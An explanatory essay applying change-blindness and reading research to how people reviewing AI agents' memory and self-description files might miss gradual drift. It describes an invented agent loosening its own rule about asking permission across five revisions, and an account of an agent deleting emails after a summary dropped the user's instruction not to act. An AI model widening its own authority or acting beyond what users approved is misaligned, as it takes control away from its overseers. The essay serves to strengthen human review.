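# Why people miss gradual changes in text, and what this means for reviewing AI agents' memory

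## What a person reviewing an AI agent's notes has to notice

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Some agents keep notes between sessions in plain text files, and some also load a text that sets out their role, values and manner. The agent is often allowed to edit both. A reviewer is a person who reads these files at intervals to check on the agent. Part of the reviewer's job is to notice drift, which is a series of changes that each look minor but add up in one direction.

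In an invented example, an agent works inside one folder, its workspace. Anything it does elsewhere, such as sending an email or posting in public, counts as acting outside the workspace. One line of the agent's self-description covers such actions, and the agent revises that line five times over some months.

| Revision | Wording | What the agent may do outside the workspace without asking |
|---|---|---|
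| Original | Ask before acting outside the workspace. | Nothing |
| 1 | Ask before acting outside the workspace, unless the user has already approved the action. | Actions the user has approved |
| 2 | Ask before acting outside the workspace, unless the user has already approved a similar action. | Actions resembling one the user approved |
| 3 | Ask before acting outside the workspace, unless the user would probably approve. | Actions the agent expects the user to approve |
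| 4 | Ask before acting outside the workspace if the user would probably object. | The same, and actions where the agent cannot tell what the user would think |
| 5 | Act outside the workspace without asking, unless the user has objected. | Anything to which the user has not yet objected |

None of these revisions requires a bad motive. The first may have followed a complaint from the user that the agent asked about an email she had just told it to send, and the second extends the same exception to the next email of that sort. Under the third, whether the agent asks depends on how it predicts the user will react, rather than on what she has said. The fourth looks like a plainer wording of the third, but it changes what happens in doubtful cases. An agent that cannot predict the user's reaction had to ask under the third revision but may go ahead under the fourth. The agent originally needed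 the user's approval, but after the fifth revision it has to ask only if she has actually objected.

### Memory files and self-descriptions

A memory file is text that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. A self-description states the agent's role, values and manner, and the software loads it into the agent's sessions. Both matter because the underlying model carries nothing over between sessions by itself. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what is on disk and that there is "no hidden state".

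The files are written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. An OpenClaw agent has a MEMORY.md file for lasting facts and decisions, which loads at the start of a session, and a dated file of notes for each day. Its self-description, SOUL.md, covers persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* says this file loads every session.

People and agents both write these notes. OpenClaw's setup program creates the first SOUL.md, and the starter text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by telling the agent that the file is "yours to evolve". It also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, which works only if the agent complies. Users can also ask the agent to rewrite the file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt for this, and one of the prompt's eight instructions is to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which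 might well include a rule about asking permission.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, divides the work more strictly. People write the standing instructions in its CLAUDE.md files, though Claude will add to them on request. Claude keeps separate notes, called auto memory, based on the corrections and preferences it encounters while working. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions.

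Three operations change an agent's notes, and they leave different traces. Appending adds text without changing the old lines. OpenClaw, for instance, has the agent save important context before the software condenses a long conversation, and at that point the agent can only add new text to the day's notes. An appended line can still alter the effect of an old rule. If the notes tell the agent to ask before sending emails, and the agent later adds "the user is happy for routine emails to go out", the rule covers fewer emails than before, even though its wording is the same.

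Qualifications are easily lost when a text is summarized. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, gives an example that is made up, like the one above, in which a user says "I like mild spicy food". One summary later the note reads "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. A similar loss happened to a real user, Summer Yue, in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction, and the agent began deleting mail while she typed orders to stop. This was one sudden loss in a conversation rather than gradual drift, but it shows that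 a summary can drop a prohibition and keep the task.

Rewriting changes lines in place. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a background process that does this, by default at three in the morning. A model compares candidate notes with the current MEMORY.md and decides which to add, which to merge with existing entries and which should replace them. Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten the index of its notes when it nears a size limit, and to merge or drop stale entries.

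An earlier copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* from 2026 has the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". The later copy has "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The new rule is looser for actions the user requested, because it exempts them, while the old rule covered any external action the agent had doubts about. It is stricter for unrequested posts, which now need a check even when the agent has no doubts. The project made this change when it revised the template, and no agent had drifted, but a reader still needs both wordings and some thought to work out whether the rule has become looser or stricter.

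A changed line's effect on behaviour is harder to determine, because the agent tends to follow the text it reads but nothing forces it to. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and points users who want to block an action to a separate mechanism. OpenClaw likewise warns that memory can record an approval without enforcing any policy. A reviewer who finds that the rule about asking is intact therefore knows what the instruction was, but not whether the agent obeyed it. She may not even know whether the agent read it, because Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, and OpenClaw truncates the loaded copy of an overlong MEMORY.md while leaving the file on disk whole.

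### Three ways to detect a change

A reviewer can see a change happen, compare the current text with her memory of an earlier version, or put the two versions side by side. These tasks place quite different demands on her.

A reviewer sees a change happen only if she is looking at the right place at the right moment and the change is abrupt enough to catch her eye. People seldom watch an agent's files this way. Claude Code displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories" while it works, which give an attentive user a reason to look, but they do not show the wording of the notes. OpenClaw's rewrite runs at three in the morning, when anyone is unlikely to be watching.

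A reviewer who opens the file once a month and reads it through is comparing it with her memory of an earlier version. To notice that a line has changed, she must have read it before, remember enough of its wording, and recall that wording as she reads the new version. How much she needs to remember depends on the revision. If she remembers only that the agent "has to ask", she would probably notice the change at revision 5, which begins with the word "Act". The same memory wouldn't help at revision 2, where the agent still has to ask and only the exception has widened. Which version she remembers also matters. The baseline is the earlier state, written down or remembered, with which someone compares the present one, and a monthly reader's baseline may well be last month's text.

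Reviewers who place two texts side by side do not have to remember the earlier one, but someone must have kept it. Software can then produce a diff, a display of exactly which words or lines differ. The reviewer still has to choose the earlier text. A last-version comparison sets the current file against the one just before it, and a fixed-baseline comparison sets it against one preserved early version. Comparing revision 4 with revision 3 shows a small change of phrasing, while comparing it with the original shows that a condition has been added.

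OpenClaw's nightly process checks each rewrite of MEMORY.md against the last version. According to OpenClaw, the software stores the previous file before each rewrite, lists the numbers of added, merged and superseded entries in a diary for people to read, and rejects a rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the previous entries. The limit applies to each rewrite separately, so several rewrites can together remove more than that. Lam and colleagues instead measure drift against a fixed reference. They convert the current memory and a record of the ground truth into vectors that represent their meaning, then subtract the cosine similarity of the two from one. The score grows as the memory moves away from the record, however many steps that takes. But it might not register a change from "unless the user would probably approve" to "if the user would probably object", because the topic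 and most of the words stay the same.

A diff also doesn't interpret the changes it shows. It shows that "unless" was replaced by "if" and "approve" by "object", but the reviewer has to work out that doubtful cases are now decided the opposite way. When a model has rephrased a whole file, the diff marks nearly every line, and the reviewer has to find the one that matters.

### Three ways to fail

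If the agent in the example reaches revision 5 and its reviewer hasn't reported a problem, at least three different things could have gone wrong. People who write about gradual change often fail to distinguish them.

The reviewer may not have noticed that the line changed. She reads revision 5, assumes the line was always worded that way, and moves on. Psychologists call this change blindness if the change is easy to see once someone points it out. A diff would help because it would show her the change she missed.

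A reviewer can also notice every change but compare it with the wrong version. She reads each revision, correctly judges that it differs only slightly from the one before, and never adds up the differences. This is a shifting baseline. Her point of comparison moves along with the notes, so the total change looks smaller than it is. A diff against the previous version would reinforce the mistake, so she needs to compare the notes with the original wording.

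The remaining possibility is that she knew the original rule, saw that the agent no longer had to ask, and let the change stand, perhaps because months had passed and nothing bad had happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. Showing the reviewer what changed doesn't fix this, because she already knows, but a rule about who may relax the standard and on what grounds might. Accepting the change can also be reasonable. A user who has watched an agent handle her email sensibly for half a year may have good reason to stop wanting to be asked. Acceptance is a failure when the standard was still supposed to hold and nobody decided to give it up.

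Asking a reviewer what has changed often shows whether she missed a change, judged it from a moved baseline, or accepted it. If she cannot say, she did not notice. If she describes the latest edit accurately but calls it trivial, her baseline has probably moved. If she can recite the first and last wordings and explain why the last is fine, she has accepted the change. The distinction affects what evidence from other fields can show. A person in a laboratory who fails to see a picture change has not noticed it. A fisheries scientist who treats the fish stocks from early in her career as normal is judging from a moved baseline. Space shuttle engineers had recorded damage and came to accept it, so their history is weak evidence about whether people overlook things.

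### The claim and the contrary view

The claim to test is that competent people who read an agent's files in good faith will usually miss slow, cumulative change, because each step is small. This is stronger than saying that some reviewers sometimes miss some drift, which few people would dispute. If the claim is right, asking a person to look over an agent's notes now and then offers little protection against drift, however conscientious the person is. The claim also depends on agents' files drifting in the first place, which researchers have only begun to measure.

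The opposing view is that text with a full version history is unusually easy to check. A reviewer can read a self-description directly, unlike the numerical weights of a neural network. If every version survives, she can compare any two, find the session in which a line changed and restore the old wording. She can also open the first version in seconds, whereas a fisheries scientist cannot go back and observe the sea of 1950 for comparison.

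The claim that reviewers miss gradual changes is most plausible when they rely on memory, while the opposing view describes reviewers who compare texts side by side. This difference explains much of the disagreement. The rest is partly about whether reviewers open old versions at all, and whether they go back to the first or only to the most recent. It is also about judgement, because a reviewer who compares both texts can still accept the changes she sees.

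The contrary view also assumes that earlier versions of a memory are available, but they may no longer exist. It fits best with Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in that service creates a version that nobody can alter afterwards. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from and roll back to an earlier version. They can also redact content from the history. According to a third-party guide, *Claude Managed Agents*, versions are kept for 30 days, with recent ones kept for longer. If that is correct, the original wording of a line that drifted over six months could be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

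If the version-control program git is installed, OpenClaw sets up a repository for new workspaces, but under OpenClaw's instructions the owner saves each snapshot by hand, and a diff can compare only saved snapshots. For Claude Code's own notes, Anthropic documents a timestamp of the latest write but no store of earlier wordings, so a reviewer who hasn't kept copies has to rely on memory to notice changes.

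## Pictures that change slowly while people watch

A sudden change in a scene produces a small flicker that draws attention to it. If a blink, an eye movement, a film cut or a blank screen coincides with the change, the flicker no longer stands out, and people miss changes they would otherwise spot at once. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) describes an experiment in which half the viewers failed to notice two cowboys on a bench exchanging heads, because the swap took place while their eyes were moving.

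In the flicker task, a common laboratory method, a computer alternates an original picture with an altered one, with a blank screen of about 80 milliseconds between them, until the viewer finds the difference. People eventually find most changes, but they can need many alternations. People also often miss changes in a variant without the blank, where experimenters flash a few shapes on the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. The shapes don't cover the change, and someone who knows where to look can see it happen, but the shapes apparently pull people's attention elsewhere. As Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) explain in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, this is evidence against the idea that people miss changes because the blank wipes out their impression of the first picture.

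Whether people notice a change also depends on whether they expect one. *The hazards of perception*, a paper on driver education, describes a demonstration in which an experimenter stopped a pedestrian to talk, workmen carried a door between them, and a second person took the experimenter's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers an explanation for similar failures in films, where a scarf can vanish between two shots without the audience noticing. Viewers who do not know to look for such errors may be taking in the general scene, which a missing scarf hardly affects. A reviewer of an agent's notes could be in either position, depending on whether she opens the file to look for changes or to find out what the agent has been doing.

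### Removing the interruption

Simons and colleagues tested whether people would also miss a change that happened in full view with nothing to distract them. For each film, they edited one thing in a photograph and made the original dissolve into the edited version over 12 seconds. In the first experiment, an object such as a chimney faded into or out of the scene. In the second, an object or region changed colour. Each film had 144 frames, so the change looked smooth, but a viewer attending to the right spot could see it happening. Viewers searched for a change and, when the film ended, clicked where they thought it had occurred.

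A comparison group saw the original picture for 11.25 seconds, then a grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the edited picture. Another group saw only one picture and guessed what the experimenters would change, which gave a rough estimate of how many correct clicks were luck. The groups were small. In the first experiment, 11 people watched the dissolves, 13 saw the grey screen and 11 guessed. The second experiment had 12 people in each group. Nine other people saw the two versions swap instantly, to check that the changes were large enough to see.

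| What changed | Instant swap | Grey screen between pictures | 12-second dissolve | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| An object or region changed colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

The gap between the instant swap and the dissolve is large in both rows, so people miss many slow changes that they would see if the change were sudden. The evidence that slow changes are harder to find than interrupted ones is much weaker. For objects, people found more of the slow changes (64%) than the interrupted ones (57%), but the difference could easily be chance. For colours, they found fewer of the slow changes (31% against 41%), but the difference is barely statistically significant. Simons and colleagues suspected that fading objects were easier to notice because a half-faded chimney is transparent and looks wrong in a photograph, while every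 intermediate colour looks plausible. They also point out that the two conditions are hard to compare, because someone who glances twice at the same spot during a dissolve sees only part of the change, while someone who looks before and after the grey screen sees all of it.

The size of the altered area made no reliable difference, although in the first experiment it ranged from less than 1% of the picture to almost 10%. The viewers' strategy may have mattered more. Simons and colleagues speculate that people watching a dissolve expect the change to catch their eye and so make little effort to memorize the scene, while people who expect a blank know that they will have to remember it. One participant in a pilot study realized that memorizing would help, so she studied the picture at the start of the film, closed her eyes, and opened them again at the end.

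### Faces and large blocks of colour

People can miss slow changes even in facial expressions, which they are very practised at reading. *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (David, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 85 students viewed photographs of three actors in everyday scenes. Over 12 seconds, either one actor's expression changed between neutral and emotional or an object changed colour. Although the students knew they were looking for a gradual change, only about 15% noticed the change of expression on a single trial, and even fewer noticed the change of colour. Detection was about three times as high when a quarter-second blank separated two still pictures, and the students identified more than 80% of the changes when one picture instantly replaced the other.

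Compared with the earlier experiments, this is better evidence that slow changes can be harder to find than interrupted ones. David and colleagues used the same scenes for faces and colours, the changed areas were larger than in the 2000 colour experiment, and there were no half-transparent objects to reveal the change. They also discarded trials on which a student clicked in the right place but admitted to guessing. This scoring was stricter than that of Simons and colleagues, which may explain part of the drop from 31% to 15%.

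More recent experiments used bigger targets and many more people. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) analysed responses from 923 people recruited online, who each watched one 20-second cartoon scene. A large object or surface near the centre, such as a car or a floor, changed colour over 16 seconds. One to three other details changed in a second each, so the researchers could ask what had changed without hinting at a slow change. Viewers reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. Almost nobody noticed a change from yellow to orange, while about a quarter noticed one from blue to yellow.

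Yellow and orange are neighbouring colours, and viewers might have found them hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore took three scenes in which none of 50 viewers had noticed the slow change, and made the same colours change quickly. Nearly 80% of a new group noticed. In two follow-up experiments, people watched five slow changes in a row and reported fewer than 1% of them. The rate was low partly because the researchers had picked videos whose slow change nobody had spotted before. More interestingly, detection did not improve from the first video to the fifth, and the few people who spotted one slow change never spotted a second.

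The quick changes could have drawn attention away from the slow ones, or led people to look only for quick changes. Frey and colleagues tested this with videos that contained only a slow change, and viewers still reported just 4 out of 174. These viewers were told to look for changes but, unlike the students in the face experiment, were not told that a change might be slow. A reviewer who is alert to sudden, alarming edits in an agent's notes could also miss gradual ones, though the experiment tested video rather than text.

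### What viewers remember of a change they missed

People who miss a change as it happens could still notice it afterwards by comparing the scene with their memory of how it began. *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 2004) examines why this often fails. In the experiments, a view of a natural scene rotated in one-degree steps. People often missed the rotation and came to treat a substantially different view as a continuation of the first. When the scene then jumped back to the original view in a single step, people who had missed the gradual rotation reliably noticed the jump.

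The return to the first view stood out to those viewers. If they had still been comparing the scene with that view, the return should have looked familiar and the rotated view odd. Hollingworth and Henderson conclude that visual memory updates to match the current state of a scene even when the viewer has not noticed any change. The result therefore combines failing to notice with a shifting baseline. The viewers' point of comparison moved without their knowing it, and without their deciding that each new angle was close enough to the last.

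Simons and Rensink describe a related result with a photograph in which a building gradually disappears over 12 seconds. Many viewers do not notice, but when they see the original photograph again, they realize that the building had disappeared. They infer the difference, probably from long-term memory, without having perceived the change. Simons and Rensink insist on separating inferred differences from perceived changes, because the mechanisms may be quite different.

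Simons and Rensink also warn that change blindness does not show that viewers store almost nothing of what they see, though many people had drawn that conclusion. A viewer can store a detailed picture and still miss a change. The picture may fade or be replaced by a new one before the viewer can compare the two. It may be stored where the processes for noticing change cannot reach it, or in a form they cannot use. The viewer may also have a usable memory but never compare it with the current picture. Simons and Rensink wrote that no experiment up to then had ruled out all of these possibilities, so change blindness reveals limits on seeing change but provides little evidence about how much people remember.

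In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what was left in memory. They showed people the slow colour videos, covered the scene, then showed a comparison picture and asked whether the object's colour matched its colour just before the cover appeared. Some people saw a plain grey cover, which left their brief visual impression of the last moment intact. Others saw a busy cartoon, which overwrote that impression, so they had to rely on a longer-lasting memory.

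With the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the initial one. With the cartoon, they accepted both about equally often, and a colour from halfway through the change at least as readily. They weren't just guessing, because they were much less willing to accept a very different colour, such as purple when the car had gone from yellow to orange. In another experiment the colour never changed, and people who saw the cartoon cover accepted a neighbouring colour that had never appeared about as often as the real one. Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers have a precise memory that fades quickly and a stable memory that is too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. The evidence for the precise memory is weaker, because it depends on the difference between the two covers, which was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not in the second.

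On this account, comparing the memories would not help, because neither contains the information the viewer would need. Frey and colleagues therefore predict that people should notice even a slow change if the colours are far enough apart to be distinguished in coarse memory. Their other 2024 paper comes close to testing this, since some of its videos changed from purple to orange or from blue to yellow. People noticed these changes more often, but about three quarters still missed the change between blue and yellow. This suggests that coarse memory is only part of the explanation, and that many viewers remembered enough to detect the change but did not use that memory. However, the procedures differed, because a spoken word told people in the memory experiments which object to think about, and viewers of the purple and orange videos had no such help.

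*Slow change blindness from serial dependence* proposes that people miss slow changes because they see a thing as more like its recent past than it is, a tendency called serial dependence. The appearance of a slowly changing object would then lag behind its real state, so people could miss the change without any failure to compare. The paper also points out that comparing two scenes is a fundamentally different task from watching one continuously, because a continuous change has no clear before and after.

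### Overconfidence about noticing

Most people firmly believe they would notice changes as large as the ones in these experiments. Psychologists call this mistaken belief "change blindness blindness". Simons and Rensink suggest that it may help explain road accidents in which a driver looked but did not see, because drivers wrongly assume that anything unexpected will draw their attention. The belief may also make people worse at the task. If Simons and colleagues are right about strategy, the people who watched the dissolves expected to see the change, so they did not memorize the scene.

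People are better at judging their performance on a trial they have just completed. In the face experiment, the students rated whether they had seen the change, had only felt it, or were guessing. They were less confident about the gradual changes, which they also detected less often. But the students knew that every picture contained a change, so anyone who found nothing could tell that she had missed something. A reviewer who reads an agent's notes and notices nothing cannot tell whether the notes are unchanged or she missed an edit. Unless someone later shows her what she missed, she has no reason to revise her opinion of her own reading. The viewers who watched five slow colour changes without improving were in much the same situation.

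### From a dissolving photograph to a file read once a month

For someone who opens a memory file once a month, what matters is how much the text has changed since her last visit. If an agent loosens a rule in five small steps between two visits, she sees the same two texts as she would if it had made one large edit. She never watches the text change, so the missing flicker cannot explain why she misses an edit. Serial dependence would not explain it either, because it distorts what people see from one moment to the next, and she reads the same line a month apart. The low detection rates for dissolves are therefore poor evidence about periodic review, even though dissolves look like the closest match to slow drift.

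The grey-screen group is a better match for a reviewer, because those viewers also had to compare what they saw with a memory of what was there before. They found 57% of the object changes and 41% of the colour changes, including some by lucky guesses. Their task was easier than a reviewer's in that the gap lasted only a quarter of a second, they had just studied the picture for 11 seconds, and they knew that exactly one thing would be different. But a reviewer can take as long as she likes over the file, and she can remember a rule in words, such as "it always asks first", which is harder to do with the exact shade of a wall. Experiments with pictures alone can't show whether reviewers are better or worse off overall. Experiments that replace words between two readings of a text are a more direct test.

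The findings about memory are more likely to carry over to text. If a reader remembers a rule as coarsely as the viewers remembered a colour, several wordings will match her memory equally well. Her memory may also update with each reading, as the viewers' memory did with the rotated scenes. The version she compares new text against would then change even if she never noticed an edit.

Knowing what to look for probably helps. Simons and Rensink report that people find changes faster when they affect something central to the meaning of a scene, and that American football experts spot meaningful changes in pictures of the game better than novices. A reviewer who decides beforehand to check the permission rule may well do better than one who reads the whole file for anything unusual.

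The rotation and the vanished building both suggest that showing the original again is worthwhile, since people who had missed every step noticed the difference when the first view came back. In the rotated scene, though, viewers noticed a departure from the view they had grown used to, and the result doesn't show that they recognized the first view as the correct one. A reviewer who sees the original rule again after months of looser versions might find that the original looks strange. The return to the first view also changed the whole scene at once, while restoring an "unless" in the middle of a long file changes very little of the page. The reviewer might miss it if nothing marked the line.

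## Words replaced between two readings of the same text

Psychologists at the University of Glasgow and elsewhere have adapted change-blindness experiments to reading. A person reads a short passage, the screen goes blank for a moment, and the passage appears again with at most one word replaced. The reader knows that a word may change and has to say whether one did. In *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, Sanford, Sturt and colleagues presented the method as a counterpart to change-blindness experiments with pictures.

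Readers also overlook letters that change while their eyes are moving, but that effect has little to do with this task. Slattery, Angele and Rayner (2011), in *Eye Movements and Display Change Detection During Reading*, attribute the effect to the suppression of vision during the movement.

### Hats, caps and dogs

Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, used the task to test how much of a word's meaning readers keep. They varied how close the new word was in meaning to the old one, changing "hat" to either "cap" or "dog", and whether the word was in the focus of its sentence. The focus is the part that carries the main point, often by answering a question someone has asked or might ask.

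In the first experiment, the researchers controlled focus through sentence structure, using constructions like "It was John who called", which single out John. In the second, they changed the preceding sentence. One version of a passage began "Everybody was wondering which man got into trouble" and continued "In fact, the man with the hat was arrested." Here the hat is in focus because it identifies the man. The other version began "Everybody was wondering what was going on that night", which makes the hat a passing detail.

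Readers usually noticed when the hat became a dog, whether or not the hat was in focus. They noticed the change to a cap more often when the hat was in focus. Sturt and colleagues attribute the difference to how specifically readers store the word's meaning. Someone who remembers only that the man wore something on his head can rule out a dog, but a cap fits that memory as well as a hat does. Focus leads readers to store a more specific meaning. This resembles the explanation for the slow colour videos, where several colours fitted the viewers' coarse memory of a car.

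Later, 32 Glasgow students took a similar test while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They read 56 short passages twice each, at their normal pace, with half a second between the readings. Half of the passages were changed for the second reading. In the passages that the researchers analysed, every replacement word was close in meaning to the original, such as "door" for "exit" or "puppy" for "kitten".

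| Position of the word | Noticed a change that had occurred | Reported a change that had not occurred |
|---|---|---|
| In focus | 77.6% | 15.6% |
| Not in focus | 65.6% | 20.8% |

The students answered "change" or "no change" without pointing to the word, so some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. A simple correction uses the rate of false reports, *g*, as the rate of guessing. If *h* is the rate of correct "change" answers, the estimated rate of real detection is (*h* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), or about 73% for words in focus and 57% for the others. Even after the correction, the students caught more than half of the near-synonyms that were not in focus. This does not fit well with the claim that careful readers usually miss small changes, although the students had the earlier text fresh in mind.

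The eye tracker showed that on the first reading, the students looked at the word no longer when it was in focus than when it wasn't. They apparently noticed more changes to words in focus because they had stored those words in more detail. On the second reading they sped up, from about 6.5 seconds a passage to 4.9, and about a third of the time their eyes at first skipped the word that mattered. They may still have read it, because people can often read a word slightly to the side of where they are looking. A reviewer rereading a familiar file probably speeds up too, and she may skim the standing rules because she thinks she knows them.

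The students also knew they were looking for changes. In an older rereading experiment, researchers replaced some words with synonyms on the second reading without asking the readers to look for changes. The readers said afterwards that they had not noticed any. The two experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot establish how much being told to look for changes helps.

### Reading that is good enough

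Psychologists call the general theory behind these results "good-enough" reading. It holds that people build a representation of a text only as detailed as the task seems to need. Ferreira and Patson (2007) review the evidence. For example, "Mary and John saved $100" could mean $100 each or $100 together, and readers seem to leave this open until later text requires an answer. In another example, people consider where to bury the survivors of an air crash without noticing that survivors are alive.

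Reading this way is usually efficient, since most details never matter. But a reviewer can miss a change this way, because the details of a rule may matter only after they change. Suppose she reads "Ask before acting outside the workspace" and remembers that the agent asks first. She has no reason to decide whether sending a calendar invitation counts as acting outside it. If the line later reads "Ask before sending messages outside the workspace", it still matches what she remembers, although the agent could now change files elsewhere without asking.

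People also check information less closely when it appears in an aside than in the main clause of a sentence. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, played 64 sentences to 32 students and asked whether each was true. Some contained a well-known fact with one detail made false, placed either in the main clause or in an aside between commas. For instance, one version of a sentence made the false claim that only humans have livers in its main clause, and another made it in an aside. On average, the students caught 16.0 of 18 false facts in main clauses and 14.6 of 18 in asides. A second experiment with written paragraphs found a difference in the same direction.

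The students still caught about 81% of the errors in asides, so putting an error in a subordinate clause makes it only slightly harder to notice. They were also checking facts against general knowledge, which is a different task from comparing two versions. A reader can tell that a sentence about livers is wrong without having seen it before, but needs to know the earlier version of a permission rule to tell that it has been loosened.

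Baker and Wagner also recount an earlier experiment by Baker in which students read that Ronald Reagan had been governor of Montana. When asked to underline anything hard to understand, 24% noticed the error, compared with 51% when Baker warned students that some passages would contradict what they knew. Most knew that Reagan had governed California, so the warning helped by making them use knowledge they already had.

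A Danish experiment with the word-replacement method found that readers paid more attention to a subordinate clause when it carried the main point of the sentence, so grammar alone does not determine which part readers attend to. In "I think that he left", for example, the main point for most readers is that he left. An exception to a permission rule could also be the main point if the reader wants to know when the agent may act alone.

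Writers can deliberately draw attention to words with devices such as italics, which Sanford, Sanford and colleagues call "attention capturers" in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*. Readers notice changes to italicized words more often. *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* (2009) concludes that focus strengthens memory for some parts of a sentence and suppresses it for others. If so, putting one rule in italics or bold could make edits to the words around it harder to notice.

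Readers sometimes notice even changes that are close in meaning. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" might become "plant", "rose" or "prince". Readers who saw both sentences in one language noticed nearly every change, whatever its kind. Bilingual readers, who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, noticed changes more often when the changed word was in focus or the new word was unrelated in meaning. The results may differ because the monolingual readers could match the exact words, while the bilingual readers had to compare meanings. After a month a reviewer has probably forgotten most of the exact words, so she would be more like the bilingual readers.

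### Wording fades before meaning

An experiment from the 1960s measured how quickly memory for exact wording disappears. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard one sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage or had been changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The test sentence came immediately after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage.

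People detected every kind of change well when tested immediately. After 80 syllables, roughly half a minute of speech, they detected changes of form at nearly chance level. They still detected changes of meaning well, even after 160 syllables. The researcher concluded that listeners keep the exact wording only until they have understood the sentence, but store the meaning.

This is evidence that people can notice some small edits. Listeners who had already forgotten the wording could still tell when a few altered words reversed the meaning. But some of the changes in meaning in this experiment were substantial, such as one that swapped the sender and the recipient of a letter. The close replacements in the Glasgow experiments, such as "hat" to "cap", alter the meaning more than a change of form does but less than that swap. The same is true of many edits that loosen a rule. For example,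 "the agent must ask" and "the agent should ask" describe almost the same behaviour, and a reader might easily remember them as the same instruction.

People can also briefly miss large changes. *Testing the limits of the semantic illusion phenomenon* reports on the brain activity of people listening to stories in which a character's nature changed radically. Their brains didn't show the usual early response to a word that doesn't fit, but a later response began about half a second after the word. The researchers infer that the listeners briefly accepted the story and then caught the problem. That delay would hardly matter to someone reading a file at her own pace.

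Changes to punctuation seem to disturb readers less than changes to words. *Processing punctuation and word changes in different editions of prose fiction* describes an experiment in which people read passages from Dickens and Henry James that exist in more than one version. Both kinds of change slowed readers, but only a changed word also slowed them for the rest of the sentence. How strongly people's eyes reacted to the changes was closely related to whether they could report them. In rules, though, a punctuation mark can matter as much as a word. For example, "Ask before emailing clients, who have complained" covers all the clients, but without the comma it covers only those who have complained.

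### Which edits a reviewer is likely to miss

The ranking below starts with the edits to a self-description that are probably hardest to catch. It is an inference from these results, because the experiments used stories and everyday sentences, not rules for agents.

| Edit | Earlier text | Later text | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened modal verb | The agent must ask before posting. | The agent should ask before posting. | The meaning is close and the word is a grammatical one. |
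| Altered qualifier in an aside | Emails, which the user approves first, go out on weekdays. | Emails, which the user sees first, go out on weekdays. | The new word is close in context and outside the main point. |
| Narrowed scope | Ask before external actions. | Ask before public actions. | Both versions fit the memory that the agent asks. |
| Reversal through a small word | Do not post without approval. | Do post without approval. | The meaning changes completely, but the only altered word is easy to pass over. |
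| Reversal in the main verb | Ask before posting. | Post without asking. | The main point and the most prominent words both change. |

The best evidence about modal verbs comes from an experiment in *Grammar is background in sentence processing* (2020), in which readers had to notice words missing from a text. They paid more attention to lexical words, such as full verbs, than to grammatical ones. Linguists usually count "must", "should" and "may" as grammatical, so the words that state how binding a rule is may be among those readers notice least. The experiment removed words instead of replacing them, so it supports the top row only indirectly.

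The position of the small-word reversal is the least certain. A reader who remembers the original meaning should notice the change, but only if she works out what the new sentence means. If she skims and recognizes "post" and "approval", she might supply the missing "not" herself. The order of the first three rows is also debatable. There is better support for the gap between those rows and the last one, because readers in the experiments usually caught distant changes even in unemphasized positions.

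By the same reasoning, the second of the five revisions in the invented example at the start should be the hardest to catch. It changes only "the action" to "a similar action", deep inside an exception. The third keeps the verb "approve" and changes the words around it, from "has already approved" to "would probably approve". The fourth swaps "unless" for "if", but it also replaces "approve" with "object", a more noticeable change. The first should be easier because it adds a whole clause to a short rule, although none of these experiments tested added clauses. The fifth, which begins with "Act", should be the easiest.

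The reviewer may be able to improve these odds. In the second experiment by Sturt and colleagues, a question in the opening sentence determined whether readers stored the details of the hat. A reviewer who asks herself "When may this agent act without asking?" before she opens the file might put the exceptions in focus in the same way. She would have to ask it at every reading, including the first, because a question cannot restore details she never stored. A question in the reader's head also may not work as well as one in the text.

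### From one replaced word to months of edits

The students in these experiments compared two versions of a few sentences, usually seconds apart, and each passage contained at most one change. A self-description is longer, and the reviewer may not have seen it for a month. By then she probably remembers a rule's meaning less precisely than the students did, so the experiments' detection rates likely overstate how well she would do.

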